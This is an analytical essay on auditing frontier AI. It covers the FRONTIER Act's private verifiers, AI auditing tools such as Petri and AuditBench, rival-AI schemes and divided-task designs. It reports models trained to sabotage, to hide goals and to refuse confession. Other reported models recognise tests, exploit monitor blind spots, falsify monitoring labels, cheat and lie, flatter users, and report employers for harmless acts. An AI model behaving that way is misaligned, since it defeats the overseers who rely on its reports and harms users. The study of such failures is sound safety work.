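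These are strong powers, but they come late. An agent monitor that misses a tenth of serious violations is badly flawed, yet it may run that way for a year without making a catastrophe imminent. Fathom (2026) praised the bill and asked for a wider range of tools to make companies close such gaps early, which would be a sensible amendment.

### State law and the bill's prospects

The bill would prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the clause. States could still regulate how businesses use AI and protect children from it, and their attorneys general could sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

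In a release, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues for a single national standard that spares smaller innovators. The preemption clause goes further, because it covers every AI developer while the bill requires audits only of large ones. A state couldn't order a catastrophic-risk audit of a small frontier developer, and the federal law wouldn't require one.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and records that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said Congress could combine the bill with others for a floor vote in December. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told the same outlet that both large developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing, which should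 help the bill.

Even if the bill became law as soon as the end of December 2026, compulsory assessments need not begin before the middle of 2028. The Under Secretary would have until about the end of June 2027 to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to retain a verifier.

For now, developers face a mixture of state laws, unfinished bills and a European code. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's SB 813 stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned a new version for 2026 with a different form of legal protection. Fathom has since announced that Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot.

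| Measure | What it provides | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety rules for frontier developers | State law that the FRONTIER Act would displace |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports from large developers | State law, effective January 2027, that the FRONTIER Act would displace |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary certification by licensed private bodies, with a defence in court | 2025 bill that stalled that year |
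| California AB 1405 | A state register of AI auditors | Bill introduced in 2025 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | A pilot in which private verifiers check AI products against state safety standards | Voluntary scheme that has passed the legislature |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluation of models that could pose systemic risks | Voluntary code that helps developers show compliance with the binding AI Act |

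The European code covers model testing but doesn't require a full audit of the company. Developers that sign it can skip the outside evaluation if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few people do these evaluations.

### Would developers choose the most lenient verifier?

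Scholl thinks a market in verifiers is "catastrophically flawed" because the verifiers' customers are the companies they examine. A developer will prefer a fast, cheap verifier that demands no more than the government's minimum, so stricter verifiers will lose business.

Builders also dislike strict fire codes, but their customers push for them because they don't want their buildings to burn down. Scholl doubts that AI customers will push as hard for strict verifiers. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who never bought the model. Some customers may even like a lenient verifier, taking it as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

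A regulator could stop companies from shopping for verifiers by assigning verifiers at random, but Scholl objects that this would eliminate the competition that was supposed to improve their methods.

Fathom's best answer is in its statement on the FRONTIER Act, which it did not write as a reply to Scholl. Fathom says that verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. Compulsory verification also helps, because a developer that disliked every verifier could leave a voluntary scheme.

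I don't think revocation alone is enough.

Catastrophes are rare enough that a lax verifier could keep a clean record for years. The Under Secretary's power to order a new assessment that tries to reproduce an earlier one looks more useful than that record. If a second verifier finds serious faults that the first one missed, the government can act before anyone gets hurt.

Repeat assessments would also weaken Scholl's objection to random assignment. The government could plant faults, count how many each verifier catches, and send more work to those that catch the most. Verifiers would then compete to find problems, and developers' preferences would matter much less. The bill permits repeat assessments but doesn't require them.

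### Government inspectors

Some critics would rather have a government agency do the review, an alternative associated with Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. A developer can't dismiss a government inspector or look for a friendlier one, and the inspector's salary doesn't depend on pleasing the developer. Inspectors with security clearance could also compare a model's abilities with classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers.

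The FRONTIER Act's adequacy standard provides an even better argument for government inspectors. Applying it means making value judgments that testing cannot settle, such as whether a 1% chance of a pandemic is worth $20 billion. Hadfield and Clark criticize industry bodies for making value judgments without answering to voters, and a private verifier applying the standard would do the same.

Licensing also saves the government less work at the frontier than elsewhere. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials could oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But the bill's top tier would include only a handful of companies. A competitive market might then contain as many verifiers as developers, in which case the government might as well inspect the developers itself.

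A government that inspected AI systems itself would need qualified staff. Hadfield and Clark expect governments to struggle to recruit top engineers, and think public employees lack the incentives and support to invent new testing tools. The size of Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that recruitment is possible. Licensing private verifiers also requires government experts, because an official who can't evaluate a frontier model will have trouble judging whether a verifier's plan for evaluating one is adequate.

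Underfunding can also weaken government inspection. Hadfield and Clark blame the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly on the delegation of safety checks to private companies, but also on poor funding of the regulator's oversight, which government inspectors had complained about repeatedly. An inspectorate without enough staff or computing power would end up relying on the AI developer's own tests.

Governments can move quickly when they write the technical rules themselves. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a generative AI model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The test banks must hold at least 500 questions of each kind. The standard is clear and easy to check, but a model could answer 25 out of 500 forbidden questions and still pass, even if one of them was about making a virus more contagious. Private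 verifiers could replace a poor test without waiting for new regulations, if their licences allowed it.

Political control may be the biggest drawback of government inspection. In October 2023 an American executive order directed federal agencies to develop guidelines for red-teaming and tools for testing models, but the next administration rescinded it in January 2025. An agency can also quarrel with the companies it inspects. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the military's use of Anthropic's AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. If inspectors working for the same administration had then failed an Anthropic model, outsiders would have wondered why, even if the inspectors were right.

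Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that private verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Scholl replies that vaccines are politically contested even though they are safe. Private verifiers would still depend on a political appointee for their licences, though an administration that wanted a particular answer would have to pressure several organisations instead of one.

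Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers examine developers and the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to stop a model. The Act doesn't expressly let the Under Secretary send government staff to a developer to repeat a verifier's tests. Adding that power, and enough staff to use it on a sample of assessments each year, would give the government its own evidence about which verifiers are lenient.

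## The case for using AI systems as auditors

Anthropic's software handled about a billion agent decisions in August 2026. Screening them by hand, at ten seconds each, would have required more than 17,000 people working full-time that month. The case for using AI systems as auditors rests mostly on this volume, since only other AI systems could read everything that agents produce.

Reading a sample will probably miss a rare violation, as in the imagined audit. People are also slow. If an agent deletes a backup at 2 a.m., an auditor who opens the log a week later can only explain the loss. Shark adds in *AI auditing AI* that AI doesn't get tired or overlook details. It doesn't get tired, but auditing AIs have overlooked plenty of details in experiments.

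### Guardians, a Scientist AI and watchbots

In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed "AI Guardians", programs that would monitor and correct other programs. They thought people couldn't do this alone, because AI systems keep learning after launch, work in ways that even their programmers may not understand, and make many choices without human input. Their paper *Keeping AI Legal* concludes that auditors, inspectors and police need help from such programs to make AI obey the law.

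One proposed example is a self-driving car that learns to speed by observing other cars. A guardian program in the car would prevent this. Another guardian would work out why a batch of drones kept crashing. A third would warn a military contractor that was repeatedly hacked. If the contractor did nothing, the guardian would alert the contractor's clients or suspend its clearance. This third guardian would have more power than an auditor, who usually can't intervene to stop a problem.

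Etzioni and Etzioni didn't think a guardian had to be smarter than the system it monitors. The idea is appealing because otherwise every AI system would need a smarter one above it. A circuit breaker is much simpler than the wiring of a house, yet it reliably cuts the power, because it only has to measure the current and trip above a fixed limit. The comparison works better for simple rules, such as speed limits, than for sabotage in an agent's code. No such gauge exists for sabotage, and a guardian has to understand the code to spot it.

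*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proposes an overseer called "Scientist AI" that is not itself an agent. It would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own in the world. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent. If the agent proposed to delete a database, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the guardrail would block the deletion if that chance was above a set limit.

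An overseer without goals, such as a Scientist AI, would have no reason to side with the agent or mislead the people who rely on its judgments. Someone would still have to decide what counts as harm and where to set the limit. The auditing AIs tested so far are ordinary language models, much like the models they examine, so their results don't show how well a Scientist AI would work.

Trestman's working draft, *Open Watchbot Transparency*, proposes open-source auditing agents called watchbots, which anyone could run or improve and which the audited company could neither design nor control. A watchbot inside the company would see confidential data. It would give the company a detailed report with suggested fixes and the public a redacted summary. Participation would be voluntary because Trestman expects governments to move too slowly, and companies would join to earn trust. He admits several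 problems, including cost and who is liable when a watchbot misses something. If a service can't run without its watchbots, an attacker might also be able to halt it by overloading them.

Openness has a drawback that may be more serious. A company that can read the watchbot's code can see what it checks for, and could train a model until the model passes. Publishing the code but keeping the test scenarios secret would help.

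### How an auditing AI works

Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic, which uses auditing AIs on its own models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool in which an auditing model examines a target model and a third model, the judge, scores the results.

Suppose a researcher suspects that the target would switch off its own oversight if that made its job easier. A person supplies this hypothesis because Anthropic found that models in 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios. The researcher then writes a paragraph of instructions for the auditing model. In one of Anthropic's examples, the auditing model plays a hospital administrator who asks the target to review a complex case. The patient's files include a memo revealing that managers watch for expensive recommendations and shut down AI systems that make them. The target also has access to a settings file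 that can turn off the monitoring.

The auditing model then simulates this hospital in text. It writes the administrator's messages, invents the files and software tools, and makes up a result whenever the target uses a tool. If the target refuses a request, the auditing model can roll the conversation back and try another approach. It can also write the first few words of the target's reply and let the target continue from there.

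After the conversation, the judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user or trying to preserve itself. Anthropic found that the judge made up fewer details when it had to copy out the important passages before writing its summary. A person then sorts the transcripts by score, reads the most worrying ones and decides whether the target really did anything wrong. This often leads to a better hypothesis, and the researcher starts again. Using this process, Anthropic took about 15 minutes to recreate an experiment that had originally taken more than an afternoon to build.

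An auditing AI that reads the logs of working agents doesn't need to stage scenarios, because the agents have already acted. It only has to read, score and report. Logs show real behaviour, but only in situations that have come up, so a thorough audit would also need staged tests. These can present a model with a temptation it has never faced, though the model may realise that the situation is fake.

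Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 sets of instructions. Nobody had planted any faults, so the exercise has no success rate, but it did find that several models tried to report their fictional employers for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. GPT-5, one of the judges, gave some OpenAI models milder scores than the other judges did, which is one reason to worry about shared blind spots.

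### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can measure an auditing AI's success rate more easily than a human auditor's. They plant a fault in a model, restart the AI from the same point as many times as they like, and count how often it finds the fault. A human auditor who has found the fault once can't search for it again without already knowing the answer.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-known planted faults. The researchers taught a model about errors in the software that scores a model's answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model learned to do whatever it believed the software would score highly, including things that training had not rewarded. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing about this training, and three found the hidden objective.

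Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an AI investigator. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the investigator solved it 13% of the time when working alone, and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both figures may overstate the investigator's ability, because Anthropic also used this puzzle while developing it.

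The same project produced two other auditing agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most of its failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent isn't told what to look for and holds hundreds of conversations with the target at once. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but its output was a large set of suspicious transcripts for a person to read.

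A January 2026 test shows how much the person interpreting an AI auditor's transcripts matters. Researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were which. He identified all five correctly and put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97%.

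On its own, the auditing AI exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected good evidence against the other two and nearly always scored individual transcripts correctly, but it lost that evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a summary and a set of averages. One of the models it missed had written in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

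In the largest experiment, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in AI models, including flattery, invented citations and a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained four versions of a model for each behaviour, 56 in total, and taught all of them not to confess. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, or 896 investigations per set, and finished each investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour.

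With ordinary chat, at least one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied text fragments for the target to continue, which sometimes drew out things the target wouldn't reveal in conversation. The pass mark is generous, because an investigation could succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten, an error rate few clients would accept from a human auditor.

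Using only chat, the investigator spotted a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. In other cases it had the evidence but misread it. For example, one model grew more excitable as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for flattery even though Petri's summaries described it directly.

Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that only sent it text. This result fits poorly with the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues, in which access to a model's internals marks a more thorough audit. That access may still be worth having, but auditors don't yet know how to use it effectively.

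The investigator did worst against models that had learned the behaviour from examples and received the more effective training against confession, identifying their faults only 22.2% of the time across all the tools. These models had learned not to confess by practising against an automated interrogator, and a company might train its model against a public watchbot in much the same way.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and most of the targets in the main tests were also well behind the frontier. A stronger auditing AI would probably find more, but a stronger target might also hide more, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the best auditing AI of October 2026 would do against the best target.

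Stronger target models are also better at noticing tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that many capable models recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditing model redo any implausible message. Together these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models showed that they had recognised the test. About half of this recognition remained, and Anthropic couldn't measure how often a model notices a test without mentioning it. The more realistic scenarios also made the temptations to misbehave less obvious, and some models didn't notice them, so their response to temptation was never tested.

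The newest version, Petri 3.0, can run tests with the instructions and surrounding software the target has in real use. Anthropic has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others will see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the tool as a collaboration with the British AI Security Institute's red team. This arrangement is fairly close to what Trestman wanted, except that developers still choose whether to use the tool.

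Researchers have also recently looked for weaknesses in AI overseers. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists SLEIGHT-Bench, a May 2026 benchmark made up of transcripts that exploit blind spots in leading monitoring systems. A set of case studies from July includes frontier models that falsified labels used to monitor AI, which makes such models a bad choice of auditor.

### How many alarms are real?

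An auditing AI also has to avoid flagging harmless actions, which may be the harder task at large volumes. In an example with invented numbers, agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. An auditing AI catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

The AI catches 90 of the 100 harmful actions. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Of its 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, or about one in 112.

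An AI with those error rates would look reliable in a laboratory test, where harmful actions are far more common than in ordinary logs. If it reviewed 100 harmful and 100 harmless actions, it would raise about 91 alarms, and 90 of them would be real. In the January test, three of the five models were saboteurs, which is presumably well above the usual rate. Good results in experiments like that don't mean that most alarms will be real when the AI reads ordinary logs.

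Reviewing 10,089 alarms at ten minutes each would take about 1,680 hours, most of a year's work for one person. That may be acceptable for a million actions. At Anthropic's billion decisions a month, the same rates would produce about ten million alarms and require roughly 10,500 full-time reviewers, which is fewer people than it would take to read every decision but still too many to be feasible.

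Engineers could shorten the queue by reducing false alarms from 1% of harmless actions to 0.1%, or by having a second auditing AI check every alarm before a person sees it.

| Arrangement | Alarms that reach people | Real alarms among them | Harmful actions missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditing AI, as above | 10,089 | 90 | 10 | 1,680 hours |
| The same AI with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% | 1,090 | 90 | 10 | 180 hours |
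| A second AI with the original error rates checks each alarm | 181 | 81 | 19 | 30 hours |

The table's figures are optimistic because an AI that flags fewer harmless actions will usually miss more harmful ones. The figures for the second AI also depend on its mistakes being independent of the first AI's, but two similar models may well misread the same action in the same way. Even on these assumptions, the much shorter queue comes with nearly twice as many missed actions. The filters that cut Anthropic's own queue to about 50 cases a week involve the same trade-off.

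### Trusting the machine's approval

A reviewer who dismissed all 10,089 alarms without reading them would be right more than 99% of the time. After weeks of false alarms, even a conscientious reviewer could start dismissing almost all of them unread. A clean report from the auditing AI can also lead people to stop looking. Shark warns that managers and policymakers may rely on "AI-certified AI" without questioning the process behind it.

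Etzioni and Etzioni cite an older example from the ethicist Wendell Wallach about APACHE, hospital software that helps doctors choose treatments for patients in intensive care. A doctor may overrule it, but that can be very hard to do where lawsuits are common, because if the patient dies, the family's lawyer will ask why. A safety manager at an AI company would be in much the same position, having to explain a decision to delay a model that the auditing AI had approved, but not a decision to release it.

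An auditing AI's approval can also sound better than it is. In the illustrative example, 99.999% of the actions it clears are harmless, but 99.99% of all the actions were harmless to begin with.

Supporters of using AI systems as auditors reply that people should keep the final say. Shark wants people to set the standards and interpret the results, while Etzioni and Etzioni want an off switch on every system, including the guardians. This is right but not enough, because a person who only signs the AI's report adds very little. In the January test, Bowman caught the saboteurs because he went back to the transcripts. A manager who read only the summary would have approved two of them.

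An auditing AI should show the passages behind its verdict, and reviewers should read some of the transcripts it cleared. A company could also slip known violations into the queue to see whether reviewers still notice them. Airports test security staff this way by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. These precautions use up some of the time the auditing AI saved, and they don't settle who should oversee the auditors.

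A better defence of AI auditors is that without them, logs often go unread. An AI that reads every log but misses some problems is still an improvement on a flawless auditor who can read almost none of them, provided that nobody treats a lack of warnings as proof of safety. People over-trust human auditors too, as Enron's shareholders did.

### Are planted faults too easy to find?

One objection to the experiments is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a fault by training a model further on one behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, whereas a natural fault might be more diffuse. The saboteurs in the January test had not been trained to hide what they did. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditing AI more chances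 to catch them.

Researchers still have a good reason to use planted faults, because nobody knows how many natural faults a model has and so nobody can calculate what share an audit found. They can also make planted faults harder to find. In AuditBench, the average success rate fell from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. Using harder faults answers part of the objection, but the drop also suggests that auditing AIs do worst against the models that people should worry about most.

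An artificial test can also be too hard. The harmless models in the January test misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs harder to spot. Treutlein and colleagues believe the auditing AI would have caught all three saboteurs without help if the saboteurs had been compared with the public version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Auditing AIs have also found faults that nobody deliberately trained into a model. Anthropic credits one of its agents with surfacing behaviours later described in its published assessment of Claude 4, and auditing AIs have caught models reporting a company for dumping clean water. These findings show that the method can work outside the laboratory, but they don't show how much it missed.

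Poor results on planted faults are more informative than good ones, because an auditing AI that misses a planted fault will probably also miss subtler faults that nobody intended. If it finds every planted fault, it should then be tested on harder ones.

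## The case for rival AI systems and divided tasks

Madison wanted each branch of government to have a motive to resist encroachment by the others, and an auditing AI lacks such a motive. Competition might supply one, because a system with rivals could gain by exposing their misconduct. Alternatively, a designer could split a task among several systems so that none can do much harm alone, whatever its motives. Neither approach requires a written constitution for AI.

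### Rivals with a reason to report each other

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin argues that nothing has ever restrained powerful people except competition with other powerful people under rules, as in markets, courts and elections. A defence lawyer looks for holes in the prosecution's case because that is how she wins. Brin would set AI systems against one another in a similar way, since people will soon be too slow to catch an AI that cheats. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* traces the idea to a book of the same name by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

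Rivalry between AI systems only works if people can tell them apart. An AI system can copy itself, so one that misbehaved could come back under a new name. Brin would therefore give every powerful system a registered name and a "soul kernel", a file stored in one specific piece of hardware. The system could work anywhere, but anyone dealing with it could contact the kernel to check the system's identity. Brin prefers hardware because a clever enough AI might forge a purely digital ID. Weaker systems would need a registered one to vouch for them.

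Once systems have lasting identities, they can have reputations. People, companies and other AI systems could refuse to do business with a system that won't identify itself or has lost its kernel after misconduct. Brin expects such boycotts to spread much faster than a parliament can pass a law.

Systems would have a motive to report harm because one whose report stops some harm might receive more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources. Nobody would have to list the forbidden behaviours in advance. Brin also hopes the method would keep working as AI improves, because the watchers would improve too.

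Suppose two AI systems compete to supply a hospital with drugs, and one finds that the other has faked its temperature records. The first system sends the evidence to some kind of court. If the court agrees, the offender loses its contract and perhaps its kernel, and the system that reported it gets more computing time. Brin declines to design the court. This is a large omission, because the rest of the proposal depends on someone deciding which reports are true.

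The court would also need to set rewards and penalties carefully. If a system earns 100 hours of computing time for a confirmed report and loses nothing for a rejected one, it gains by accusing its rivals even when it has little evidence. If it loses 300 hours for a rejected report, reporting is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% sure that the court will agree. This would prevent most frivolous accusations, but it would also discourage a report from a system that is 60% sure a rival is about to poison a reservoir. The court could reduce the penalty for mistaken warnings about serious harms, though systems would then have a reason to exaggerate the harm.

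Another difficulty is that rewarding the best informers with computing power makes them stronger. Brin wants the rivals to be roughly equal in strength, but eventually one of them might become too strong for the others to check. Paying an informer's owner money instead would slow this down, at least until the owner spent it on computing power.

Giving AI agents separate names doesn't make them rivals either. Anthropic could register each of its 30,000 internal agents separately, but they would still work for one company and probably run on a handful of models. To be real rivals, the systems would have to come from different developers that would gain from each other's embarrassment. Brin says he doesn't know whether his scheme would work, but he claims that nothing else could.

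### OpenAI's early belief in many AIs

OpenAI's founders also hoped that having many AIs would make AI safer. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview from the company's launch that December. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether sharing AI with everyone might help a "Dr. Evil". Sam Altman answered that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that "many, many AIs" would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more worried about a single AI so powerful that nothing could counteract it.

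Altman's answer relied on good users outnumbering bad ones, without Brin's registered names or rewards. Alexander objected that numbers may not matter. He imagined a nuclear bomb that anyone could build from car parts, and that would destroy half the planet if the builder made a mistake. Sending the instructions to every household would prevent a monopoly on the bomb, but somebody would soon blow up the world. He argued that with open AI, the most careless developer would set the pace for everyone. *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015), a blog post from the same month, made a similar comparison to handing out nuclear technology in the hope that good owners would outnumber bad ones.

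Defenders may have to stop every attack, because an attacker needs only one to succeed. If friendly AI systems stop 99% of attacks and attackers make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. That risk is tolerable for frauds that a bank can refund, but not for attempts to start a pandemic.

Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if AI improved slowly, because there would then be many systems of similar ability and time to adjust them. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from well below human ability to far above it too quickly for anyone to respond. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to his post, argued that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have, so secret projects would be hard to hide and governments could stop them.

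That is a good answer about training a frontier model, but it is weaker for models that a developer has already released, because running or modifying a model takes much less hardware than training one. It also makes governments the main safeguard, when the original hope was that other AI systems would be.

AI companies now emphasize the risks of openness more. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards. OpenAI still describes open source as part of "democratizing access". Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspect that stricter scrutiny of open models would entrench the largest companies. Keeping the weights private lets a developer shut down a dangerous model, but it leaves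 fewer rivals to watch one another.

Open models also fit badly with Brin's scheme, because he wants each powerful system to have a known location, and anyone can run a downloaded model on their own machines without a kernel. Other systems could refuse to trade with such a model, but while that would hurt a dishonest merchant, it wouldn't affect someone who only wants help making a virus.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

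In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran a trial in which each examined the other's public models. Each company ran its own internal safety tests through the other's public API, and each relaxed some of its own filters so that the other's tests could run. They published their results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, and a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025) covers OpenAI's tests of the Claude models.

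Anthropic's main method resembled Petri's, with versions of Claude as both auditing model and judge. The judge nearly always scored transcripts without any sign of which model had produced them. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests, including those for bomb recipes and spyware. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 recommended risky, high-fee investments to a 68-year-old widow who needed a steady income, because its employer wanted the fees. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In the worst cases, models at first questioned a user's apparent delusions but later encouraged them.

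OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 would follow instructions, resist manipulation, admit ignorance and behave honestly under pressure. Both models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. On difficult factual questions they refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, which avoided many errors but made the models less useful. They sometimes complied with harmful requests rephrased as questions about history.

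OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios 100 times each to see whether models would cheat or lie. In one, the model faced an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of cheating and lying overall, and OpenAI found almost no difference between its own models and Anthropic's.

Anthropic and OpenAI were fairly generous to each other, though competitors might be expected to exaggerate each other's faults. Anthropic ranked an OpenAI model level with its own or above it. In one test, Claude scored slightly worse than o3. A less scrupulous competitor could have published the raw scores, but OpenAI's staff reread the transcripts and concluded that most of the gap came from errors in OpenAI's grading software. For example, when a landlord wanted to hide discrimination, Claude Opus 4 gave advice on following fair housing law, and the software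 marked the answer as a failure.

Each lab's unfamiliarity with the other's models caused more trouble than bias did. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of transcripts. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of that difference to how well the models could work with Anthropic's imperfect software, which discarded a model's hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI had designed many of its tests around its own models' weaknesses, so it could easily have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude.

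The exercise also covered only models that the public could already use, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports came out. Neither company examined the other's internal deployment or training records. Even the lowest assurance level defined by Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1, requires more access than this, since the auditor also sees some internal documents.

The exercise also did not test the motive that Brin relies on. Neither company stood to gain by exposing the other, and they exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. A harsh report might have provoked a harsh reply or ended the cooperation. Their generosity toward each other is therefore weak evidence of how rivals would behave if a damaging report could win them customers.

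Access depended on goodwill, which was limited. On 1 August 2025, after the tests but before the reports, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude's programming interface. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had found OpenAI engineers using its coding tool to test GPT-5, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. OpenAI said it used the access for standard benchmarking and safety improvements. Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons, but a company that can revoke its examiner's access has a good deal of power over the examination.

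The companies drew different lessons. OpenAI wrote in its report that it was critical for AI labs to "continue to hold each other accountable", and OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* relays a similar appeal from co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. Bowman and colleagues expected such joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising, and preferred to publish test materials for anyone to use. A neutral evaluator could combine the two approaches by running tests written by rival developers, so that each developer is tested using its competitors' expertise without giving them access to its systems.

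### Dividing one task among several systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked on AI at Oxford, relies on limiting each system's powers rather than on competition between systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he treats advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, and questions the common picture of it as a single mind pursuing goals. A service that designs computer chips, for instance, needn't also order the materials or decide how many chips to make.

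Drexler's later "open agency model" applies this approach to large projects. In this model, some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them and help people choose, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps. Further systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Each job has a budget and a schedule.

Drexler mentions travel planning as a simple case. Suppose a charity wants to send 20 people to a three-day conference in Lisbon for no more than £15,000. Several planning models each write a few itineraries, but they have no access to booking sites or money. Other models check the prices and connection times and point out weaknesses. The office manager compares the best three plans and picks one with a later flight, because two travellers have small children. A booking agent receives that plan and a payment card that stops working once £15,000 has been spent or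 Friday ends. A monitor compares each booking with the plan and can freeze the card.

| Part | What it can do | Which power it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning models | Write itineraries | Choosing one or spending money |
| Critics | Find faults and compare plans | Making bookings or giving final approval |
| Office manager | Set the goal and choose a plan | None in principle, but has little time to check details |
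| Booking agent | Buy what is in the chosen plan | Changing the plan or exceeding the budget |
| Monitor | Freeze the card | Booking anything itself |

Suppose one planning model has a hidden bias toward an expensive hotel chain. It can put the chain in its own itineraries, but the critics may notice the price, and the manager can choose another model's plan. A single agent with the same bias could book the rooms before anyone checked the plan.

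The planning models still have more influence than the table suggests. The manager can choose only from the plans they write, and so has little real choice if every model favours the same chain. Using planning models from different developers therefore helps. In an exchange with critics, Drexler also argues that deliberate variety makes it harder for AI systems to conspire.

Drexler's model divides roles but doesn't strictly require several different systems to fill them. Drexler notes elsewhere that language models can readily play many of these roles. Using one language model throughout would be cheap, but if it overlooks a visa requirement when it writes the itinerary, it may well overlook it again as a critic.

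Some critics doubt that useful AI can be divided in this way. They argue that a set of narrow services may be too weak for difficult work, and that an extremely capable service may be dangerous by itself. Drexler replies that designers can divide the labour and still make each part as capable as they like, because the safety comes from limits on what each part may do.

This works well for money, since even a very capable booking agent can't overspend a card with a fixed limit. It works less well for persuasion. A very capable planning model might write a plan that looks harmless to every critic but contains a damaging step. Drexler suggests that people should reject badly explained plans, but a deceptive plan could be explained very well.

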